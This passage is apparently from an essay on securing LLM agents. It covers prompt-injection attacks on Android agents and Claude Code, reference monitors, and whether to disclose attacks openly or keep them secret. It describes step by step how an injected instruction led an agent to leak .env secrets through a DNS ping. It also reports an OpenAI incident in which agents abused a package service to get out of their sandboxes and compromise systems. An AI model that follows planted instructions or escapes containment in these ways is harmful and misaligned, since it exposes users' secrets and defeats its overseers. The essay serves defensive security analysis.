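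In the researchers' demonstration, a user asked AppAgent to send Alice a WeChat message. The malicious app altered a screenshot so that it seemed to ask for different text. AppAgent typed that text, which contained a harmless command, and the PC ran it, saving the name of the current folder in a file. A real attacker could have downloaded and run a program instead.

The study's abstract says that an app could do this without any special permissions, but the demonstration used two, one for drawing over other apps and one for writing to shared storage. The researchers also showed the agent an invisible notice to wait three seconds, which they say gave them more time to alter the screenshot. The notice probably made little difference, because AppAgent saves and copies the screenshot in one function, without calling the model in between. The alteration had already worked in 19 of 20 trials without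 the notice.

Secrecy would probably have delayed the discovery of the command flaw more than that of the other flaws, because it isn't visible in normal use. But someone with a copy of the program could still have found it by getting the agent to type unusual characters. Until then, outside defenders would not have known about it either.

### No reply from the maintainers

Zhang and colleagues had trouble finding someone to report the security flaws to. The projects' GitHub pages offered no private way to report them, and the security teams at companies such as Tencent and Alibaba do not clearly cover open-source research projects. The researchers sent reports to public contacts and through third-party reporting services, and allowed 90 days for repairs where they could.

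The first author said the maintainers had not replied to private emails, according to *Open-Source Android AI Agents Could Let Invisible Screen Text Run Code* (The Hacker News, 2026). The paper appeared on 1 July, and on 17 July The Hacker News found the flawed code still in the main versions of all five projects. AppAgent's code removed spaces and single quotation marks from the model's text but left the characters that separate commands. The researchers had no evidence that anyone had used the attacks outside a laboratory.

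MobA and Open-AutoGLM each had a flaw that the other avoided. MobA sends screenshots straight to the PC, which leaves no file for an app to alter, but the PC's interpreter could run commands contained in the text MobA typed. Open-AutoGLM encodes the text it types so that the interpreter can't read any of it as a command, but an app could alter its screenshot files. Each project's maintainers could have copied the other's solution, though such repairs depend on someone actively maintaining the code.

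These two repairs would be permanent, and publishing them would not weaken them. An attacker could no longer run a program on the PC. But the model would still read faint text on the screen and might follow it, so an attacker might still get the agent to send Alice a different message.

### Rules outside the model

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) is a position paper by researchers at Google, NVIDIA, several American universities and two security groups. It argues that designers should secure the whole system and treat the model as an untrusted component, just as an operating system treats a program that might be malicious. The model may request any action, but a separate component, called a reference monitor, checks each request against a written policy and refuses those that break it.

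For this to work, the monitor has to check every request that matters, including those that reach the outside world indirectly. The policy should also give the agent only the permissions its task requires (least privilege), and the model must not be able to change the policy. Amp, a coding agent, broke this last rule because it could edit its own settings file. A planted instruction could make it add harmful commands to the list of commands it could run without approval.

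An attacker who reads such a policy learns what the agent cannot do and may notice something its developers forgot to forbid. But knowing that the policy denies access to a file does not give the attacker access to it. As with Mistral's repair of LeChat, how the attacker influenced the model also doesn't matter, because the monitor checks only the action.

The paper analyses eleven attacks that researchers demonstrated on real systems, including closed products such as ChatGPT, Microsoft 365 Copilot and Claude Code. J. Rehberger published the Claude Code attack in August 2025.

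### A secret in an address

The attack took place in five steps:

1. The attacker hid an instruction in a code file.
2. A developer had Claude Code work on the project, and the agent read the file.
3. The instruction led the agent to open another file, called .env, where developers often keep passwords and access keys.
4. The agent ran ping, a command that checks whether another computer is reachable, and put the secret in the address.
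5. To look up the address, the developer's computer sent a query to the domain name system (DNS), the internet's directory of names. The query carried the secret to the attacker's server.

Claude Code required the user's approval for many commands that could contact an unknown site, but its developers had mistakenly let ping run without approval. Its closed code offered little protection, since users can see which commands run without approval.

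The obvious patch, requiring approval for ping, closes only one route. The model can still follow the planted instruction, and the next attacker will look for another command that can send data without approval.

Least privilege is a stronger remedy. Blocking the agent's access to either .env or unknown servers would have stopped this leak, however the attacker had worded the instruction. The network rule would have had to cover DNS queries as well as web pages, because the leak used DNS.

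Some tasks require both the file and the network, such as testing a program that logs in to an online service. For these tasks, the designers could use information-flow control, which labels data by its source and tracks the labels as the data moves. The agent could read the key and use it with the right service, but the monitor would reject a command that sent data labeled "secret" anywhere else.

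This is hard to do with a language model, because the model mixes everything in its prompt. Once the model has read the key, the monitor has to treat anything the model writes as possibly containing the key. Soon every output carries every label, and the labels no longer distinguish safe actions from dangerous ones. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* treats this as an open research problem and suggests, among other things, removing or changing an input to see how much that input affects the agent's next action.

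### What the limits cost

A coding agent without network access can't leak a key over the network, but it can't install a software library or read online documentation either. A strict information-flow rule might prevent an agent that had read a password file from publishing its finished code. A developer can allow exceptions, but an attacker could use each one to get data out.

The July 2026 incident at OpenAI shows how much damage an exception to a network restriction can do. In internal tests with some of the model's safeguards switched off, OpenAI restricted its agents' internet access but let them download software packages through a shared service. The agents got the service to send other requests for them and used its storage to communicate between sandboxes that should have been separate. They then compromised systems at Hugging Face and at OpenAI itself without direction from an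 outside attacker.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues that the sandbox in this incident was incomplete, because the package service could do much more than deliver packages. It makes this argument against the view, held by some people, that such incidents show no sandbox will contain a sufficiently capable model. The paper's argument is fair, but the agents needed the service for their work, and developers will often have to choose between providing such a service and restricting the sandbox.

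It is also hard to decide in advance which permissions an agent needs. A phone app does a fixed set of things, so its developer can list its permissions once, but an agent's task changes with every request and sometimes halfway through one. A language model could translate each request into a policy, but then the system's security would again depend on a model's output, and nobody yet has a reliable way to check the translation.

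Asking the user to approve each action avoids this problem, but people may not understand what they are approving, and frequent requests take away much of the benefit of having an agent. In one of the eleven attacks, a malicious support ticket got the code editor Cursor to leak secrets, but only after a developer had turned off confirmations. The paper does not measure how much any of these limits reduces an agent's usefulness.

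Google is adding limits of this kind to Android itself. Its *Android Computer Control* describes an interface that lets an assistant ask to operate up to six apps in one session. Android asks the user for permission, runs the apps on a virtual device and lets the user take over, for example to confirm a payment. An assistant using this interface would not need ADB for those steps, and its screenshots might not include text that a malicious app drew over the phone's main screen.

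A task involving a seventh app therefore needs another session, and only one session can run at a time. The permission also applies to a whole app, so an assistant that may use WeChat to write to Alice can also read a stranger's WeChat message. If it follows an instruction in that message, Android has no basis for blocking it.

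## Does openness or secrecy leave systems safer?

Zhang, Xie and colleagues found AppAgent's command flaw by reading its public code, and an attacker could have done the same. Whether public code makes users safer depends on who finds its flaws first and how quickly someone fixes them.

### The case for openness

Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, apply the security profession's experience of this question to AI. They first concede that if a developer builds in every protection available and also keeps the design private, attackers may well find the system harder to break, because they first have to work out how it functions.

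One objection to secrecy is that a developer who relies mainly on it has little protection left once the secret is out, and may feel safe until then. Another is that secrecy removes a reason to fix flaws. Park and Park quote Schneier, who wrote in 2004 that software companies used to deny that bugs existed and didn't bother to fix them until people began routinely publishing them.

More people can look for flaws in an open system, an idea often summarized as "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow". Hall and colleagues give the example of NIST's competitions for new encryption standards. Every entrant must publish a full description of its design, and anyone may try to break the design before the public depends on it. Companies then use the resulting designs in products whose other parts they keep secret, so openness can be useful even when it covers only part of a product.

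Publishing an attack can also change what other organisations do. Companies and public bodies once released supposedly anonymous records, such as Netflix viewing histories, and early warnings about the privacy risk had little effect. According to Hall and colleagues, practices changed after researchers showed that they could identify people in the data. Philip Torr, who worked on the malicious image patches, gave Scientific American a similar reason for publishing that attack, saying that people who know about the weakness may deploy agents more sensibly. His colleague Paren made a similar point when he complained about companies that want security through obscurity.

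Hall and colleagues accept that open source has limits, and they don't ask developers to disclose everything. They cite Schneier's point that open source improves security only if people study the code and developers fix bugs promptly, and Sharma's argument that those who benefit from open-source software have too little incentive to develop it further. This problem seems to have affected the Android agents, whose maintainers did not reply to the researchers.

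The evidence for openness is mostly professional experience, and Hall and colleagues describe much of it as folklore. Park and Park knew of no rigorous test, partly because nobody can observe how an open system would have fared if its owner had kept it closed.

### The case for secrecy

Secrecy makes an attack more expensive to prepare. An attacker who wants money should go ahead only if

N × p × v > C

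where N is the number of agents the attack could reach, p the share of them on which it succeeds, v the average gain from each success, and C the cost of preparing it. Suppose that 10,000 people use an agent, the attack succeeds on 1% of them, and each success brings in $50, for a total of $5,000. If the harness is public and preparation costs $1,000, the attack is profitable. If the harness is closed and working it out costs another $10,000, the attacker loses money and will probably choose another target.

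With 100,000 users, however, the total gain is $50,000 and the attack is profitable despite the secrecy. Secrecy therefore protects a little-used agent better than a popular one. The attacker also pays the extra cost only once, and anyone who buys or copies the results avoids most of it.

Keeping a detail secret can also stop attacks that weren't designed for the specific target. NIST's *Guide to General Server Security* (2008) suggests installing server software under non-standard folder and file names, because many attack tools check only the default locations. A determined attacker will still find the files, but will have to work harder, and the failed attempts make the attack easier to notice. Renaming an agent's actions could help in the same way. If the model keeps calling a tool name that no longer exists, it may have read text or images that someone prepared for the public version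 of the agent.

Secrecy also gives owners time to repair flaws. According to a post from CERIAS, a computer security centre at Purdue University, obscurity works in many cases, and people who publish flaws to force repairs often harm the public. But the post adds that no secret protects a flaw indefinitely, so owners should build several layers of protection that can tolerate a known flaw until it is repaired.

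Time may matter more now than when CERIAS published this advice. Park and Park note that AI tools let more people find flaws, and find them much faster, while human developers still have to check the reports and release stable fixes. Someone who uses such a tool on a public harness may find flaws faster than its maintainers can fix them.

The case for secrecy is strongest for a model's weights, because an attacker without them cannot compute its gradients. Keeping the weights secret does more than delay the attacker, but it doesn't protect against injections written in plain language.

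### NIST's advice on secrecy and deception

The NIST guide that suggests unusual file names also includes the principle of Open Design, which is close to Kerckhoffs's principle. Under Open Design, a system's security should not depend on the secrecy of its implementation or components. NIST sees no conflict between this and the unusual names, because the names are an extra measure. An administrator who uses them is also supposed to install every security update, and the updates still work if an attacker learns the names.

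The guide treats version numbers the same way. Servers often announce their software and version to anyone who connects, and NIST advises administrators to turn this off where possible. A footnote adds that this deters novices and some malicious software but not skilled attackers, who can identify the server anyway. Concealing an agent's model offers much the same protection, because skilled attackers can identify the model by fingerprinting.

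NIST's *Developing Cyber-Resilient Systems*, revised in 2021, gives deception a larger role. Its 14 techniques for keeping a system working under attack include Deception and Unpredictability. Deception includes hiding important assets, misleading the attacker and exposing secretly tainted assets to them. Unpredictability means making changes at random. These two techniques apply only to deliberate attacks, while the rest also help against accidents and breakdowns.

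NIST also says that Unpredictability always works together with some other technique. For example, a defender might move resources around a network and do so at unpredictable times. By this reasoning, a random tag in an agent's tool calls should accompany a check on what each call does, not replace it.

A developer could plant a false access key in the file with an agent's real keys. No legitimate task needs the false key, so any attempt to use it would be a sign of an attack. The harness code could be public, because attackers would learn from it only that false keys exist, not which keys on a given computer are false.

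### Who finds the flaw first

Park and Park use a game-theoretic model to study how secrecy affects who finds a flaw first. The model has two types of hacker: good hackers, who report flaws so that the owner can repair them, and bad hackers, who exploit or sell them.

Each hacker chooses one system to examine, or none. Examining an open system costs nothing, while examining a closed one costs k. If n hackers examine the same system, the chance that hacker i finds a flaw first, and so "wins" the system, is

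pᵢ = w(sᵢ) / [w(s₁) + … + w(sₙ)]

where s is a hacker's skill and w turns skill into a weight. If three hackers have weights of 1, 1 and 2, their chances are 25%, 25% and 50%. A hacker who is alone always wins.

Winning is usually worth more to a bad hacker than to a good one, because exploiting or selling a flaw can bring in far more money than reporting it. Park and Park cite earlier interviews in which an ethical hacker described turning down a life-changing sum. The two groups are otherwise alike, with the same distribution of skill. Park and Park call a system more secure if a good hacker is more likely to win and a bad hacker is less likely to.

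### Two hackers and two systems

The simplest version has two hackers, one open system and one closed system. Park and Park solve it in general terms, but an invented example with equally skilled hackers is easier to follow. Each hacker has a 20% chance of being bad, and neither knows the other's type. A win is worth 10 to a bad hacker and 4 to a good one, and examining the closed system reduces a hacker's payoff by 2.

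Suppose that bad hackers choose the closed system and good hackers the open one. Someone who examines the closed system is then alone 80% of the time and has an even chance otherwise, so they win with probability 0.8 + 0.2 × ½ = 0.9. At the open system, the probability is 0.2 + 0.8 × ½ = 0.6. The expected gains are:

| Hacker | Closed system | Open system |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | 10 × 0.9 − 2 = 7.0 | 10 × 0.6 = 6.0 |
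| Good | 4 × 0.9 − 2 = 1.6 | 4 × 0.6 = 2.4 |

This is an equilibrium because neither type of hacker gains by switching. Bad hackers put in the effort to examine a system because success is worth enough to them, while good hackers choose systems that take no effort to examine.

Secrecy therefore deters good hackers rather than bad ones. A bad hacker wins the closed system whenever at least one of the two hackers is bad, which happens 1 − 0.8² = 36% of the time. Otherwise nobody examines it. A good hacker wins the open system 96% of the time, and a bad one never does. If the hackers had unequal skills, the separation between good and bad would usually be less complete.

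If both systems were open and hackers chose between them at random, a bad hacker would win each system 15% of the time. Closing one system raises its risk from 15% to 36% and reduces the other's to zero. But the risk would also be 15% for each if both systems were closed at a cost of 2, because good hackers would have no lower-cost system to go to. The game compares open and closed systems that compete for the same hackers, so we can't infer from it whether agents would be safer if all of them were open.

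Secrecy can also work in this small game if it makes the closed system hard enough to examine. If examining the closed system reduced a bad hacker's payoff by 6, the hacker would gain 10 − 6 = 4 by examining it alone and 10 × ½ = 5 by sharing the open system. Both hackers would therefore choose the open system and leave the closed one alone. This is why Park and Park's proof for two hackers requires V_B ≥ 2k, where V_B is the value of a win to a bad hacker.

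### The general theorem

With many hackers, a high cost no longer keeps everyone out. The general version allows any finite number of systems, each with its own value and cost. The number of hackers is random with an average of λ, and each hacker has a personal motivation that multiplies the value of every system. Park and Park prove that every closed system is then more likely than every open one to have a bad hacker win it, and less likely to have a good hacker win it, under these conditions:

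- At any level of motivation, a larger share of bad hackers than of good ones exceeds it.
- Among the most motivated hackers, the difference does not fade away. Above some level, the density of good hackers' motivation stays below a fixed fraction, less than one, of the density for bad hackers.
- Examining an open system costs nothing.
- λ is large enough.

As λ grows, hackers crowd into the open systems and each hacker's chance of winning falls. The most motivated hackers, who are disproportionately bad ones, then find it worth paying to examine a closed system. A weaker result holds without the second and fourth conditions. Whenever hackers examine any closed systems, bad hackers win more of the value there than their share of the population, and less than that share in open systems.

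Park and Park also calculated how many hackers are enough, using one system of each kind and assuming that 20% of hackers are bad. When bad hackers' average motivation was twice that of good ones, an average of 6 to 28 hackers was enough, depending on the cost and on how much skill mattered. When the two averages were 2 and 1.9, the figure rose to 4,303 in the worst case. These are cautious upper limits, so the true numbers are probably lower. A widely used agent might attract enough hackers, but a firm's in-house agent might not.

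### Repair, recall and selective access

The theorem is about who finds a flaw first, and Park and Park leave out what happens afterwards. They count it as a gain when a good hacker finds the flaw first, because the owner can then repair it. This reasoning fits LeChat, which Mistral soon repaired, but not AppAgent, whose flaw remained after the researchers published their paper.

To add repairs to the example, let r be the share of reported flaws that the owner repairs before an attacker uses them. If attackers use all the others, the open system suffers an attack with probability 0.96 × (1 − r), compared with 0.36 for the closed system. These are equal at r = 0.625, so the closed system is safer if the owner repairs less than 62.5% of reported flaws in time.

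This treats a flaw that nobody has found as harmless, but it stays harmless only until someone looks for it. If the same situation arose five times, with new hackers and a new flaw in the open system each time, the chance that no bad hacker ever examined the closed system would be 0.64⁵, or about 11%.

Two features of agents make r lower than it is for ordinary software. Developers cannot recall weights they have released, so publishing a safer version does not protect people who keep running the old one. Prompt injection also has no known complete fix, so after one injection is reported, attackers can use another. Hall and colleagues mention Sam Marks's suggestion that biosecurity may be a better comparison for AI than computer security, because vulnerabilities in both are hard to fix. That difficulty weakens the case for publishing details of attacks on models, but not the case for publishing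 parser code, which developers can repair like any other software.

Park and Park also define openness more broadly than most people who talk about open-source agents. Their definition includes documentation, a promise not to sue honest researchers, and payment for reports. A company can offer all of these while keeping its code closed, and could even let selected researchers read the code under an agreement.

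In the game, a closed system costs good and bad hackers the same. Suppose instead that it costs bad hackers 2 and good hackers nothing. In the new equilibrium, bad hackers choose the open system, and good hackers split between the two so that the chance of winning is the same at both. The table compares this with the earlier cases.

| Cost of examining the closed system | Open system: good hacker first | Open system: bad hacker first | Closed system: good hacker first | Closed system: bad hacker first |
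|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 for everyone | 96% | 0% | 0% | 36% |
| 6 for everyone | 80% | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 for bad hackers, 0 for good ones | 45% | 30% | 75% | 0% |

If a company gives access only to trustworthy researchers, the closed system becomes safer than the open one. In practice, the company would sometimes admit the wrong person or turn away a good researcher who had no reputation yet. Hall and colleagues reported in 2025 that the terms of many prominent AI tools prohibited or discouraged the work needed to find flaws, and that some researchers had been told to remove parts of their findings.

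Park and Park acknowledge several limits. Their game is deliberately simple and tests only one of the arguments against obscurity. If good and bad hackers differ in ways other than motivation, the result could become stronger or weaker. The theorem might also fail when λ is very large if examining open systems takes a little effort, because only the most motivated hackers would then examine anything, open or closed. Park and Park expect the result to hold at realistic numbers. It also holds if even a small fraction of good hackers need no effort, such as people who come across a flaw by accident. The question of effort matters for LLM agents because reading an agent's harness takes time.

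Park and Park also discuss how AI tools might change hackers' incentives. A growing backlog of repairs might make good hackers less willing to report flaws. Bad hackers might gain more because AI makes flaws cheaper to exploit, although a larger supply of flaws could lower their price. Park and Park say a lower reward for good hackers or a higher one for bad hackers would strengthen their result. This is right about who finds a flaw first, but the theorem doesn't account for users benefiting less from a good hacker's win if owners repair fewer flaws.

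### Six things a developer can publish

A developer has to decide separately whether to make each part of an agent open or keep it secret. The table lists the main gains from openness and from secrecy, and whether the developer can reverse each decision.

| What the developer publishes | What honest outsiders gain | What attackers gain | Can the developer reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Researchers can study the model, and firms can run it on their own computers | Gradients for training images and computing prompts | No |
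| Harness code | Users can check where their data goes, and other developers can copy repairs | The parser's exact rules and any programming mistakes | Only by repairing or rewriting the code |
| Model name | Customers can look up the model's known weaknesses | Very little, since fingerprinting costs a few cents | Yes, by switching models |
| Action scheme | Testers and toolmakers can write compatible software | The exact text for a trained attack | Yes, if part of it changes each session |
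| Defence details | Testers can design adaptive attacks, and customers can compare products | A list of gaps to try | Partly, by changing settings |
| Vulnerability reports | Users can protect themselves, and other developers can look for the same flaw | A method that works until the repair | No |

Weights and harness code are often both called "open source", but the harness is much safer to publish. Most of what an attacker learns from the harness stops being useful once someone fixes its flaws, whereas weights remain useful as long as anyone runs that model or a closely related one. Releasing weights can also harm people who have no part in the decision. Hall and colleagues warn that even partial weights may expose private data used in training.

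Whether to disclose the model's name is an easier decision. If a vendor conceals it, an attacker can still identify the model by asking a few questions (fingerprinting), but a customer may be unable to find out whether published attacks apply to the product. Customers could use fingerprinting too, but few would think to.

Whether to disclose details of defences is harder to judge. Hall and colleagues want developers to state clearly what a system does not protect against, as good security engineers do. If a filter reads text but not images, for example, a customer needs to know this before letting the agent browse social media. An attacker would also benefit from this information, but could get it by testing the product.

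The case for secrecy is stronger for exact scores and thresholds. Hall and colleagues point out that people game a measure once they know decisions depend on it, and they know of no good parallel to this in computer security. An attacker who can see a filter's score can keep rewording an injection until it passes. A developer could therefore publish how the filter works and its test results, but keep the current threshold private and change it from time to time.

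### One flaw in many products

In coordinated disclosure, the person who finds a flaw tells the maker privately and publishes later, giving the maker time to fix it. The alternative is full disclosure, in which everyone, including attackers, learns all the details at once. Hall and colleagues describe broad support in the security profession for a private report followed by eventual publication. People still disagree about how long to wait, and the right delay depends on the flaw. A government body or another go-between can help if the finder and the maker do not trust each other.

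Reporting a flaw is fairly simple when one company makes the affected product, as with LeChat. It is harder when many agents have the same flaw, because the researcher must first work out who can fix it. If the flaw is in the model, telling the makers of GPT, Claude and Gemini would cover nearly all the agents that Staufer and colleagues indexed. If it is in something many harnesses do, such as displaying images from any address, each product's maker has to fix its own code.

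AI flaws can also affect people other than the model's maker. Hall and colleagues give the example of a model that reveals text it has memorised from its training data. A researcher who finds this flaw might tell the model's maker, the owner of the data or the people the data describes, and these groups may want different things. With an agent, the model's maker might prefer to wait for a new version, while a firm that uses the agent would want to switch off the affected feature at once.

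Telling more companies also makes a leak more likely. If each has a 2% chance of letting the secret out before the agreed date, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak is about 6% with three companies. With 30 it is

1 − 0.98³⁰ ≈ 45%

A researcher might therefore tell the model makers first and include the product makers only if they have something to fix. Releasing all the fixes on the same day also helps. An open-source project that publishes its fix early shows attackers where to look in other products, so its maintainers may need to prepare the change in private. But a common date lets the slowest company delay the rest, so the researcher also needs to set a deadline after which the others can go ahead.

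Open-weight models cause a further problem because nobody has a complete list of who has downloaded them. A public announcement may be the only way to reach everyone, but it reaches attackers at the same time. The model's maker can at least prepare a safer version and instructions first.

If a flaw can't be fully fixed, a deadline for fixing it makes little sense. The agent's maker can still use the delay before publication to block external images, withdraw permissions or require confirmation for risky actions. The researcher can then publish the type of attack, the affected products and the ways to limit the damage, but hold back the working prompt or image. Attackers would learn something from this, but without it customers would keep giving the agent access to data that its maker already knew it could leak.
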